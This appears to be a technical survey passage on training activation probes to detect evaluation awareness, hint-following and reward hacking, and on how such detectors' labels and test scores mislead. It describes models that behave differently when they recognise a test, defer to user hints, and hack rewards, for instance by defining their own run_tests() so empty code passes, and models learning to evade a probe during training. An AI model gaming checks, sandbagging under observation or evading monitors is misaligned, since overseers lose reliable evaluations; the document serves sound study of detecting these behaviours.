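Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, with one version introduced by "You are talking to a real user" and the other by "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the activations at the last token and averaged over the n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(user version) − a(evaluator version)]

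They then scaled v to length 1 to get v̂, and added α·m·v̂ to the activations at one layer during a run. Here m is the average length of an activation vector at that layer, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards deployment and a negative α pushes it towards evaluation.

The steering vector is the same as a difference-of-means probe, but a direction that steers well can still be poor for detection. Using the vector to steer three open models towards evaluation raised their average score for mentioning evaluation by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. Without steering, the probe's score barely predicted which answers would mention evaluation, with correlations below 0.19.

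Heidari and colleagues took the 16 pairs from Hua, Qin and colleagues, who tested steering in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026). Hua and colleagues trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to behave differently, but harmlessly, when tested. Documents in its training data described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use, and further training reinforced the habit. According to *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, the model also learned to treat any contact with Wood Labs, a fictional evaluation company, as a test.

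Hua and colleagues took the steering vector from the original model, before this training. When they used it to steer the trained model towards deployment, the model wrote fewer type hints, even if the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The vector could not have encoded the link between tests and type hints, because training had not yet created that link. They also needed no transcript in which the trained model failed to recognise a test, which makes steering attractive when the model almost always recognises tests.

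The section-sign study used a vector built with the same 16 pairs, again from the model before fine-tuning. It compared steering with a sentence in the system prompt saying that the interaction was not an evaluation. The table shows how often the sign appeared:

| Prompts | No change | Steered towards deployment | Told it was not an evaluation | Steered towards evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
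| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary chats | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 37.5% |

Steering removed the sign almost completely where it was already uncommon, but not where it was nearly universal. The sentence worked everywhere, though the model may have taken it as an instruction about when to print the sign. A different sentence, saying the model was deployed, left the rate on MMLU at 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

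When used as a detector, the same direction had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.49 on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, its AUROC was 0.93, but the first word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign there with an AUROC of 0.97.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and behave as usual, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use type hints more often in tests. They resampled the reasoning until a monitor found no mention of evaluation. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model 65.3 points more often. Probes trained on non-coding tasks distinguished tests from ordinary use in these responses with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

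Steering can also affect behaviour by means other than changing whether the model recognises a test. Feng and colleagues found 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested, and fixed each at its average value from other sentences. Mentions of testing fell to at most 1.4%. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in transcripts that would not have mentioned testing anyway. The loss of these mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from changing the neurons' direct contribution to a refusal direction, and refusals partly recovered when the researchers left that contribution intact.

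A drop in refusals after steering doesn't prove that the model stopped recognising the test. The effect of steering on behaviour also differs between models. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks with realistic details, but for some other models, steering towards awareness made such compliance more common. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness across models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. The models that best recognised evaluations were the least swayed by how a harmful request was framed.

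A developer therefore has to choose whether the detector should detect that the model recognises a test or that it acts on that recognition. If the target is recognition, the negatives must be tests that the model takes for ordinary use. If the target is acting on recognition, the most informative negatives are tests that the model recognises without changing its behaviour. Steering towards deployment can at best supply the first kind of negative.

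### Steered runs as negatives

A developer might run each safety test twice, normally and with steering towards deployment, and label the normal runs "aware" and the steered runs "unaware". Many of these labels could be wrong. If the section sign is a fair guide, about nine in ten steered runs on MMLU would be mislabelled.

Even with correct labels, the detector may learn the added vector. Before the model has written anything, the two runs of a test differ at the steered layer only by that vector. If its length is k, the difference-of-means probe is

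θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = −k v̂

The training returns the vector that the developer put in, with its sign reversed. If v̂ came from prompt pairs, the result is the prompt-pair probe again, and the 1,000 tests add no information. The training would return a random vector just as easily.

The separation would also be nearly perfect. The section-sign study pushed activations towards deployment by 12% of their length at each of six layers. If activations had 5,000 dimensions and followed the same bell curve in each, a push of that size at one layer would be about 0.12 × √5,000 = 8.5 standard deviations, and the AUROC would be indistinguishable from 1. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

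Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* that a monitor can learn such a signal even when the text doesn't reveal it. They added or subtracted a fixed random vector two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-14B, at the token where the model gives its answer, and chose the sign at random. Trained monitors, which were small additions to the model with access to its stored activations from the whole conversation, could still report the sign. The task would be even simpler for a linear probe at the steered layer.

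The developer can test for this problem by training a second detector on the same prompts, steered with a random vector of the same length. When Nayan and colleagues steered a Llama model, random vectors did not reproduce the evaluation vector's effects on behaviour. If the second detector separates its steered and unsteered runs as well as the first does, the first detector's AUROC is no evidence that it detects awareness. The developer can also score ordinary chats with and without the evaluation vector. The model presumably takes both for ordinary use, so a large difference in scores must come from the vector.

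Switching the steering vector off before recording the activations doesn't solve the problem, because the steered transcript still contains the test prompt and the unsteered model can recognise it again when it rereads the transcript. Rereading can work for a behaviour that consists of what the model wrote, but recognition is a state of the model while it reads.

Steering may also produce activations that never occur naturally. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave empty answers at some steering strengths. When Feng and colleagues fixed the activations of 30,000 awareness neurons, the score of a separate awareness probe fell by 1.98 before the model began to reason. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers lowered the score by 1.07. More than half of the apparent loss of awareness may therefore be a general effect of interfering with the network.

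A developer can check for this by measuring the distance from each steered activation to the nearest natural ones, including those from ordinary chats. If that distance is much larger than the usual distance between natural activations, the steering is too strong. The check should cover the layers after the steered one, where side effects can accumulate. Failing the check is a good reason not to train on those runs, though passing it doesn't prove that the steered state matches natural unawareness.

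Using the same direction to create the negatives and to detect them is circular, because adding k·v̂ lowers the score of a probe along −v̂ by exactly k, whether or not the model still recognises the evaluation. A probe built from differently worded prompts is not independent enough either. With Noël's average similarity of 0.37, a push of 8.5 standard deviations along one direction moves the score along the other by about 3.1, which still gives an AUROC of 0.99.

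The test has to use something that doesn't come from the vector. Type hints and the section sign work because the researchers can count them without reading activations. A developer who uses a second probe should first remove the component of its direction along v̂, then check whether the probe still separates steered from unsteered runs. Even then, later layers may carry other traces of the vector, so behaviour is the better test.

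With an independent label, the developer can also compare steered runs with each other. About a fifth of the steered TruthfulQA runs lacked the section sign. All the steered runs contained the same added vector, so a probe can't use the vector's presence to separate runs with the sign from runs without it, just as it can't use the presence of an honesty instruction that sometimes fails. But when the model answers the same prompt again, the sign's presence or absence rarely changes, so the two groups probably consist of different questions, and the probe could learn to distinguish the questions instead.

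## Following hints: labels obtained by removing the suspected cause

A model that nearly always gives the answer its user suggested might have given some of those answers without the suggestion. A developer can identify them by deleting the suggestion and asking again. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on the suggestion and the developer labels it positive; otherwise, the developer labels it negative.

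The second run supplies only the label. The probe trains on activations from the original runs, all of which contain a suggestion and an answer that agrees with it. The probe therefore can't tell the classes apart by detecting an added vector, an honesty instruction or a rewriter's style.

### Motivated, aligned and resistant answers

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used such labels to study motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts a hinted answer and then justifies it on other grounds. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions from four datasets on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once per option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a metadata tag marking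 the option as correct.

If h is the hinted option, nearly every response falls into one of three groups:

| Group | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | not h | h |
| Aligned | h | h |
| Resistant | not h | the same as without the hint |

The models did not follow many of the hints, especially the metadata tags and the hints on algebra questions. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded responses whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the probes had to work on cases where the reasoning didn't openly mention the hint.

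Before the model had written any reasoning, probes separated motivated answers from aligned and resistant ones with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned answers, probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and narrowly for Llama.

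This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same datasets, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had only instructions. The probes were also non-linear. Linear probes usually did worse, particularly before the reasoning, although they did better for Llama after it.

### A hint the model always follows

Suppose a model follows every hint. There are then no resistant answers, and the label becomes

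y = 1 if a₀ ≠ h, and y = 0 if a₀ = h

where a₀ is the model's answer without the hint. Nothing about how the model handles the hint enters this label. If the model always picks its most probable token, as in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the question and the hint determine the label completely. A probe can reach an AUROC of 1 by checking whether the model's own preference disagrees with the hint.

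At least one half of that comparison is easy to obtain. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, applied at the end of the reasoning, identified the hinted option with over 86% accuracy on Qwen and Gemma, even though the reasoning didn't openly mention the hint.

A detector could also do well without any information about the model. Suppose the questions have four options, the model would answer 70% of them correctly by itself, and it sees a hint for each option in turn. Of 1,000 hinted prompts, 250 contain a correct hint and 750 a wrong one:

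| Hint | Motivated | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75 | 175 |
| Wrong | 675 | 75 |

A detector that flags every wrong hint catches 90% of the motivated answers and wrongly flags 30% of the aligned ones. It needs only an answer key, yet its AUROC is ½(1 + 0.9 − 0.3) = 0.80. Computing AUROC separately for correct and wrong hints would expose this detector, since it would score 0.5 on each.

If each question has only one hint, the difficulty of the question can give the label away too. When every hint is correct, the motivated answers are those to questions the model would have got wrong, so a probe for difficulty detects them. When every hint is wrong, the aligned answers are the ones to hard questions, and the same probe works with its sign reversed. (With a hint for every option, difficulty alone doesn't help, because each four-option question contributes three motivated answers and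 one aligned answer.)

Resistant answers make the task harder for a probe that detects only disagreement, because the model's preference disagrees with the hint in those cases too. If they make up a share r of the negatives, a perfect disagreement detector has an AUROC of

(1 − r) × 1 + r × ½ = 1 − r/2

If a model gives in to half of the hints that contradict it, r is 0.6 on four-option questions and the AUROC is 0.70. The published AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 therefore don't show whether the probes predicted that the model would give in or only detected that it disagreed with the hint.

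### The margin between two answers

Oldfield and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the limiting case. Two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4 models judged whether the author of an online post was in the wrong, after the user stated an opinion. The models answered with a single token, without reasoning. The researchers dropped every case in which the model didn't follow the hint, so the label depended only on the model's answer without the hint.

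The models often didn't follow the hints. Each post appeared with hints in both directions, so half of the cases would have been positive if the models had always followed them, but only 19% to 30% were. At a rough estimate, the models followed between a quarter and two fifths of the hints that contradicted them.

One baseline needed no training. It took the model's probabilities for the two answers in the hinted run and computed

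log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

A model that only slightly prefers the hinted answer would probably have given the other one without the hint. The table compares this margin with simply asking the model whether its answer would have changed, and with trained monitors of the kind that detected the added random vector:

| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
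| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, same text in another chat format | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, same chat after an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the three control conditions, the monitors predicted what happened in the original run from activations computed in a different context. Monitors with access to the original computation scored at most 0.014 higher than the strongest control, so most of the information they used was also available when the same model reread the text. The simple margin did nearly as well, as one would expect if the task is mostly to recover the model's own preference.

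The margin is less reliable when the model's preference is unstable. In 13% to 17% of test cases, a light paraphrase of the post changed the label. Since the model followed the hint in both versions, the paraphrase must have changed the answer it gives without the hint. The margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. The monitors also did worse on these cases, though the ones trained on the original runs did best.

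The margin also failed in one version of a second task, in which an agent decided whether to accept a code change. A planted note claimed that a human reviewer had already approved the change. For Qwen3-14B, the margin's AUROC was only 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the monitor. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin's was 0.82 and the monitor's was 0.80. The monitor may have predicted the decision without the note, for example from the quality of the code, so the gap for Qwen doesn't prove that the monitor detected obedience to the note.

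Oldfield and colleagues left the two larger models out of this task because they almost always accepted the changes or almost always rejected them. The same problem could easily occur with a nearly universal behaviour. If an agent accepts almost everything with or without the note, removing the note produces almost no positives.

They also trained monitors on runs without a hint to predict whether a hint would change the answer. The negatives in that task are cases where the hint doesn't change the answer, so a hint that always changed it would leave no negatives.

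### Edits to prompts from ordinary use

Researchers who plant a hint know which cause to remove, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes that nobody planted. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, takes prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots and samples 30 responses to each. A language model flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples 30 responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

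In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly described the function as returning values up to `max`. The code adds `min` to a random number below `max`, so the result can be higher. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves the rate by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard edits between these limits. Applied to other edits of the same prompt, the rule gives:

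| Edit | Error rate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Both names changed to `a` and `b` | 3% | changes the behaviour |
| Only `max` renamed | 17% | changes the behaviour |
| Only `min` renamed | 7% | changes the behaviour |
| Names changed to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | discarded |
| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% | discarded |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% | no effect |
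| Surrounding code removed | 93% | no effect |

CHIVE can also find a contrast when the behaviour has no exceptions. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

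The researchers then tested whether tools that interpret activations help to predict the effect of an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge from a transcript whether a given edit would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour, and reached an AUROC of 0.814. With one of three tools, it scored:

- 0.810 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
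- 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder

No tool helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

These are general-purpose tools, so their failure doesn't show that a probe trained on CHIVE's labels would fail. Karvonen and colleagues did train models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, which brought Qwen3-8B close to Opus's accuracy. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. As in the experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, the model's own computation added little to what another model could learn from the text.

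### Labels from probabilities and deleted steps

A hint can influence a model without changing its answer. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, therefore labelled cases by the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

Δp = p(h with the hint) − p(h without the hint)

The hints always suggested a wrong answer. A case was labelled positive if Δp exceeded a threshold. Linear probes trained on these labels detected influence in about 14% of Qwen3-8B's responses and 38% to 39% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Across this task and two others, the probes' accuracy on new cases was 0.83 to 0.91.

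Using probabilities doesn't avoid the limiting case. If the model always follows the hint with near certainty, the first term is close to 1, and Δp is close to 1 − p(h without the hint). The label then measures how strongly the model would have disagreed, which is more informative than a yes or no but still doesn't measure how the model responds to hints.

In another task, Hong and colleagues altered the model's written work. To multiply 39 by 44, the model writes 156 and 1,560 and adds them to get 1,716. If someone changes 156 to 159 and the model then writes 1,719, it must have used the written numbers. If the total didn't change to match, the researchers labelled the answer as recalled directly. Some of these labels may be wrong, because the total would also stay the same if the model noticed the wrong number and corrected it.

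In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted whole steps from the reasoning of five models on mathematics problems. They kept problems that the model solved with reasoning but usually failed without it. They started from the shortest opening stretch of reasoning that still led to the right answer, discarded steps with little influence on the answer, and labelled these removable. They then deleted further steps one at a time, as long as at least four of five completions were correct and the model could still plausibly have written the remaining text.

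The steps left at the end, on average 18% to 31% of the opening stretch, received the label "important". Probes distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% from the text. The probes used activations from the step and the text before it, so the signal existed before the model wrote the later steps that depended on that step. Probes trained on a different model's activations, recorded while that model read the same reasoning, did equally well, so the signal wasn't specific to the model that wrote the text.

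Intervention can also create exceptions to a nearly universal output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of three models included the expected item, here Einstein, in more than 99% of responses. After the researchers inserted text into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to omit the item, the share fell to between 7% and 44%. But this adds a new cause instead of removing the original one. A probe trained on the two sets of responses could detect only the inserted text.

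### How the labels go wrong

An edit may change more than the suspected cause. Deleting a hint also shortens the prompt, and changing one character in a story can alter the plot. In CHIVE, a language model flagged about a tenth of the edits for changing several things at once. Nikankin and colleagues deleted steps instead of replacing them because replacements can introduce other differences. These side effects can make a label wrong, but they don't appear in the activations the probe trains on, so they do less harm than errors in rewritten text that is itself used as training data. But if they affect some kinds of prompt more than others, the probe can still learn to recognise those kinds.

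Sampling noise is easier to calculate. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect. With 30 samples before and 30 after, the measured rate will still move by at least 50 points in about one in 7,000 edits. With 10 samples each, which Karvonen and colleagues used for their cheaper training data, this happens in about one in 24. When the behaviour occurs 98% of the time, the noise is much smaller because the rate before the edit hardly varies. A single deterministic run shows no noise, but it produces a firm label even when the outcomes were nearly tied. The paraphrase test by Oldfield and colleagues suggests that this affects a substantial minority of cases.

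Discarding the middle cases makes labels more reliable but also makes the detector look better. Suppose the true effects of edits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, and a detector's score is the true effect plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 30 points. Its AUROC is about 0.93 for separating effects below 15 points from those above 50, but about 0.85 when the test includes every case and divides the classes at 30 points. A developer who trains on the extremes should therefore test on all cases, because ordinary use includes the middle ones.

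Removing a suspected cause can fail to reveal its influence when another cause would produce the same answer. If an expert's opinion and a metadata tag both point to the same option, and either is enough to sway the model, removing one leaves the answer unchanged. The label would then be "aligned" even though the hints determined the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that deleting a single step often had no measurable effect, so they judged groups of steps instead.

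The opposite problem occurs when causes work only together. In the `randomNum` example, renaming either parameter prevented most of the errors, so each parameter would seem to be the whole cause if tested separately. Testing the edits both separately and together distinguishes these situations, but k suspected causes have 2ᵏ combinations, so testing ten would take 1,024 versions of the prompt.

Backup causes are probably common when a behaviour is nearly universal. A model that flatters every user may react to a stated opinion, or to the tone of the message if the user states no opinion. If training has made flattery the default, no edit to the prompt removes the cause.

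Labels can also correlate with correctness even when the hints point to random options. In a separate test with planted hints, Karvonen and colleagues found that the negatives were correct more often than the positives. This probably helped Opus, which could judge the answers itself. Earlier work often avoided the problem by using only questions that the model answered wrongly. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't do this because Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently enough.

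### Dependence on one cue

The label records whether one answer depended on one cue, not whether the model tends to defer to users. Even if a model follows every hint, its answer counts as aligned when the hint matches what it would have said anyway. Developers can use these labels directly to find which answers the hint changed, but if they want to detect deference, many of the negatives may actually be positives.

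Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option, which allows a label that measures deference more closely. The model defers on a question if its answer follows the hint to every option, and doesn't defer if its answer never changes. This label no longer depends on whether a particular hint matches the model's preference. But a model that follows every hint has no negatives under this definition, so positivity fails again.

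Suppose a model agrees with the user's opinion in 98% of 10,000 answers. The developer deletes the opinion from the 9,800 prompts where the model agreed, reruns them, and finds that 60% of the answers change. This gives 5,880 positives and 3,920 negatives, all written by the model in its usual way. A probe trained on them may do very well, but it may have learned only to detect when the user's opinion differs from the model's own view.

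The 200 exceptions can help distinguish the two explanations. The model presumably held a different view in these cases and kept to it, which the developer can confirm by rerunning them without the opinion. A probe that detects disagreement will score them about as high as the 5,880 answers that changed, giving an AUROC near 0.5, while a probe that detects giving in will score them lower. With these numbers, the standard error for a probe at chance is 0.021, so the test can detect a modest difference.

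The test should use activations from before the model states its answer, because afterwards a probe can compare that answer with the user's opinion. The exceptions may also come mainly from questions on which the model is unusually confident, so a fair comparison uses positives on which it was equally confident when asked without the opinion.

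## Reward hacking: contrast borrowed from another model or an earlier checkpoint

Even if a model misbehaves on nearly every prompt, another version of it may not. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and an early one may predate the behaviour. They can also train a second copy without whatever caused the behaviour. Taking a detector's negative examples from such a model applies Rose's comparison of populations to language models. Researchers have tried this mainly for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the score used to train it.

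### How hacking spreads during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies a coding environment with a flaw of this kind. Qwen3-4B had to solve LeetCode problems and was told in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. If the model's answer defines its own `run_tests()`, that definition replaces the real one, so even an empty function passes. An answer earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if the tests pass, so a hack earns as much as a correct solution.

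Training samples 16 answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward r with those of the whole group:

a = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive a more likely and those with a negative a less likely. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem compile and none is correct, but one is a hack. The hack gets a = 3.9 and each of the others gets a = −0.26. Once all 16 answers are hacks, their rewards are equal and a is zero for each, so the reward no longer changes the model.

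All ten training runs on hard problems ended in hacking. The model could initially solve about 20% of these problems. On an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49%, 60% of runs ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues mostly count a run as hacking when more of its answers exploit the flaw than solve the problem.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give rates for individual answers in *HACKTRACE*. They told Qwen3-8B to make a set of visible tests pass "by any means necessary" and trained it on whether it succeeded. Between 82% and 91% of passing solutions cheated, and only 5% to 8% of all attempts were honest passes. In one setting the figures were 85.1% and 8.3%, which implies that 56% of attempts passed and 44% failed. A developer would therefore have many attempts that weren't successful hacks, but most would be failures, including some failed hacks.

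Counting failed hacks as negatives can make a detector much worse at recognising shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues collected attempts from the model before this training. Where the model could edit the tests, 2,478 of the attempts held back for evaluation involved a shortcut, but only 333 of those passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. Activation-based detectors trained to recognise any shortcut detected shortcuts with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.998. Those trained to recognise only successful shortcuts had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65, because their training data labelled most shortcuts as negative.

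Hacking is less common outside the environment that taught it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports hacking rates on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, for models trained to solve number puzzles in code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was at 3% after an initial round of fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Other tasks can therefore supply honest answers from a model that hacks, but then the honest and hacked answers differ in task as well as behaviour.

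### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. The initial hacking rate doesn't determine when onset occurs. In the paper's experiments, a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach onset than one that hardly hacked.

They built a simulator that gives each problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack or anything else. At each step it samples answers and updates the probabilities, including those of other problems, because learning to hack one problem can make hacks on others more likely. They fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would begin under eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The median onset was off by 11.3%,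 compared with 23.5% for a prediction based on five real runs of the same recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. The recipes have to draw on the same pool of problems, so the simulator can't handle new ones.

Sampling more answers per problem made hacking start earlier, presumably because a rare hack is then more likely to turn up and earn a reward. Putting easy problems first had the same effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. Problem orders designed using the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

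The checkpoint at the onset is useful for training a probe because about half of its answers are hacks, so one model can supply both classes. A developer can use a forecast to decide roughly when to save it, or save checkpoints often. The 50% is an average, and some problems may already produce only hacks, so the developer still has to sample each problem repeatedly and keep those that produce both classes. In Duan's tests, fine-tuning noticeably weakened about half of the probes, so a probe trained on this checkpoint may not work on the final model, where it is needed.

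### Probes from other domains and from the same flaw

Wong and colleagues compared a probe trained on other kinds of deception with one trained on the specific flaw in the coding environment. The first used existing datasets of lies, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. The second used answers to 704 separate LeetCode problems, sampled from the original model and from three reward-hacking models at the end of their training. A program labelled these answers by running the code against the real tests.

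On coding answers, the deception probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and the specific probe 0.983. The deception probe's threshold was a further problem. Wong and colleagues set it to flag 5% of honest cases in the deception data, and it flagged nearly twice that share of honest coding answers:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual rate on coding answers | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
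| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

At its own best threshold, the specific probe caught 92% of hacks, and 92% of the answers it flagged were hacks. Together with the reported accuracy of 93.5%, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 5.5%. Two other environments gave similar results. For sycophantic medical advice, the AUROC was 0.65 for a probe trained on other data and 0.91 for a specific one. For biographies padded with invented facts, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.92, though the specific probe was tested on only 93 answers.

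Wong and colleagues then used the coding probes during training, subtracting points from flagged answers. They also trained a reference model in the same environment with the flaw removed. With the deception probe, models still hacked in most runs, and they solved slightly fewer problems than before training and far fewer than the reference model. The specific probe suppressed hacking, but models could learn to evade it unless the run used one of the three random seeds that had been used to generate the probe's training data.

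That dependence on the seed may mean the specific probe partly learned features of those three hacked models. The models presumably hacked most of the time, so most of the honest training answers probably came from the original model. The test answers came from the same two sources, so the AUROC of 0.983 doesn't distinguish between detecting hacking and recognising answers from the hacked models.

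### Detecting the model instead of the behaviour

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They gave both versions the same prompts, labelled the activations by which version produced them, and trained a monitor to tell the two apart. They then compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. On the hacking versions, F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that are flagged), was between 0.78 and 0.96.

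A monitor that only recognised the hacking version could do as well. It would flag every answer, so its recall would be 1 and its precision would equal the behaviour rate p. Its score would be

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives 0.78 to 0.96 when 64% to 92% of the answers are hacks, and 0.99 when 98% are. Wilhelm and colleagues also tested versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets and found that the monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples. The score would also rise if the monitor measured how much of this fine-tuning a model had received.

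Fine-tuning leaves traces that a probe can detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. It succeeded for only 39% without them, even when it could ask the models ten times as many questions.

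The traces seem to come from training on uniform data. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them, and the broad training that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, but a model trained that way only on coding problems with the same flaw could plausibly have strong traces too. A commercial model trained on many tasks might not.

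Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, measured how much such traces could help a probe. Probes separated models fine-tuned on wrong answers from models fine-tuned on right ones almost perfectly. But in a control experiment, probes detected fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 whatever the training data contained. The direction for wrong answers was largely distinct from the direction for fine-tuning, so the first probes were not detecting only fine-tuning. Their performance still fell to near chance when the same questions were paraphrased.

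Testing on new prompts doesn't expose the problem if the models are the same ones used in training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned models to keep a secret word. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from answers to unrelated requests. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the same models appeared in training and testing, so the probes may have recognised each model instead of its word. A better test would hold out whole models, such as one hacked model and one reference model from new training runs.

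They also found that a learned reader can perform worse when the behaviour is present throughout its training data. They trained activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, on models with a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. Something present in every training example doesn't help to tell examples apart, which may be why the oracles learned to ignore it.

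Suppose traces of the hacked model's weights shift activations by three standard deviations, as the rewriter's style did in the earlier example, and hacking shifts them by one. The probe's AUROC again falls from 0.99 in its own test to 0.59, this time among the hacked model's own answers. If the probe is used as a monitor, with the threshold set to flag 5% of the reference model's honest answers, it catches 94% of hacks but also flags 88% of the hacked model's honest answers.

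### OLMo 2 before and after preference training

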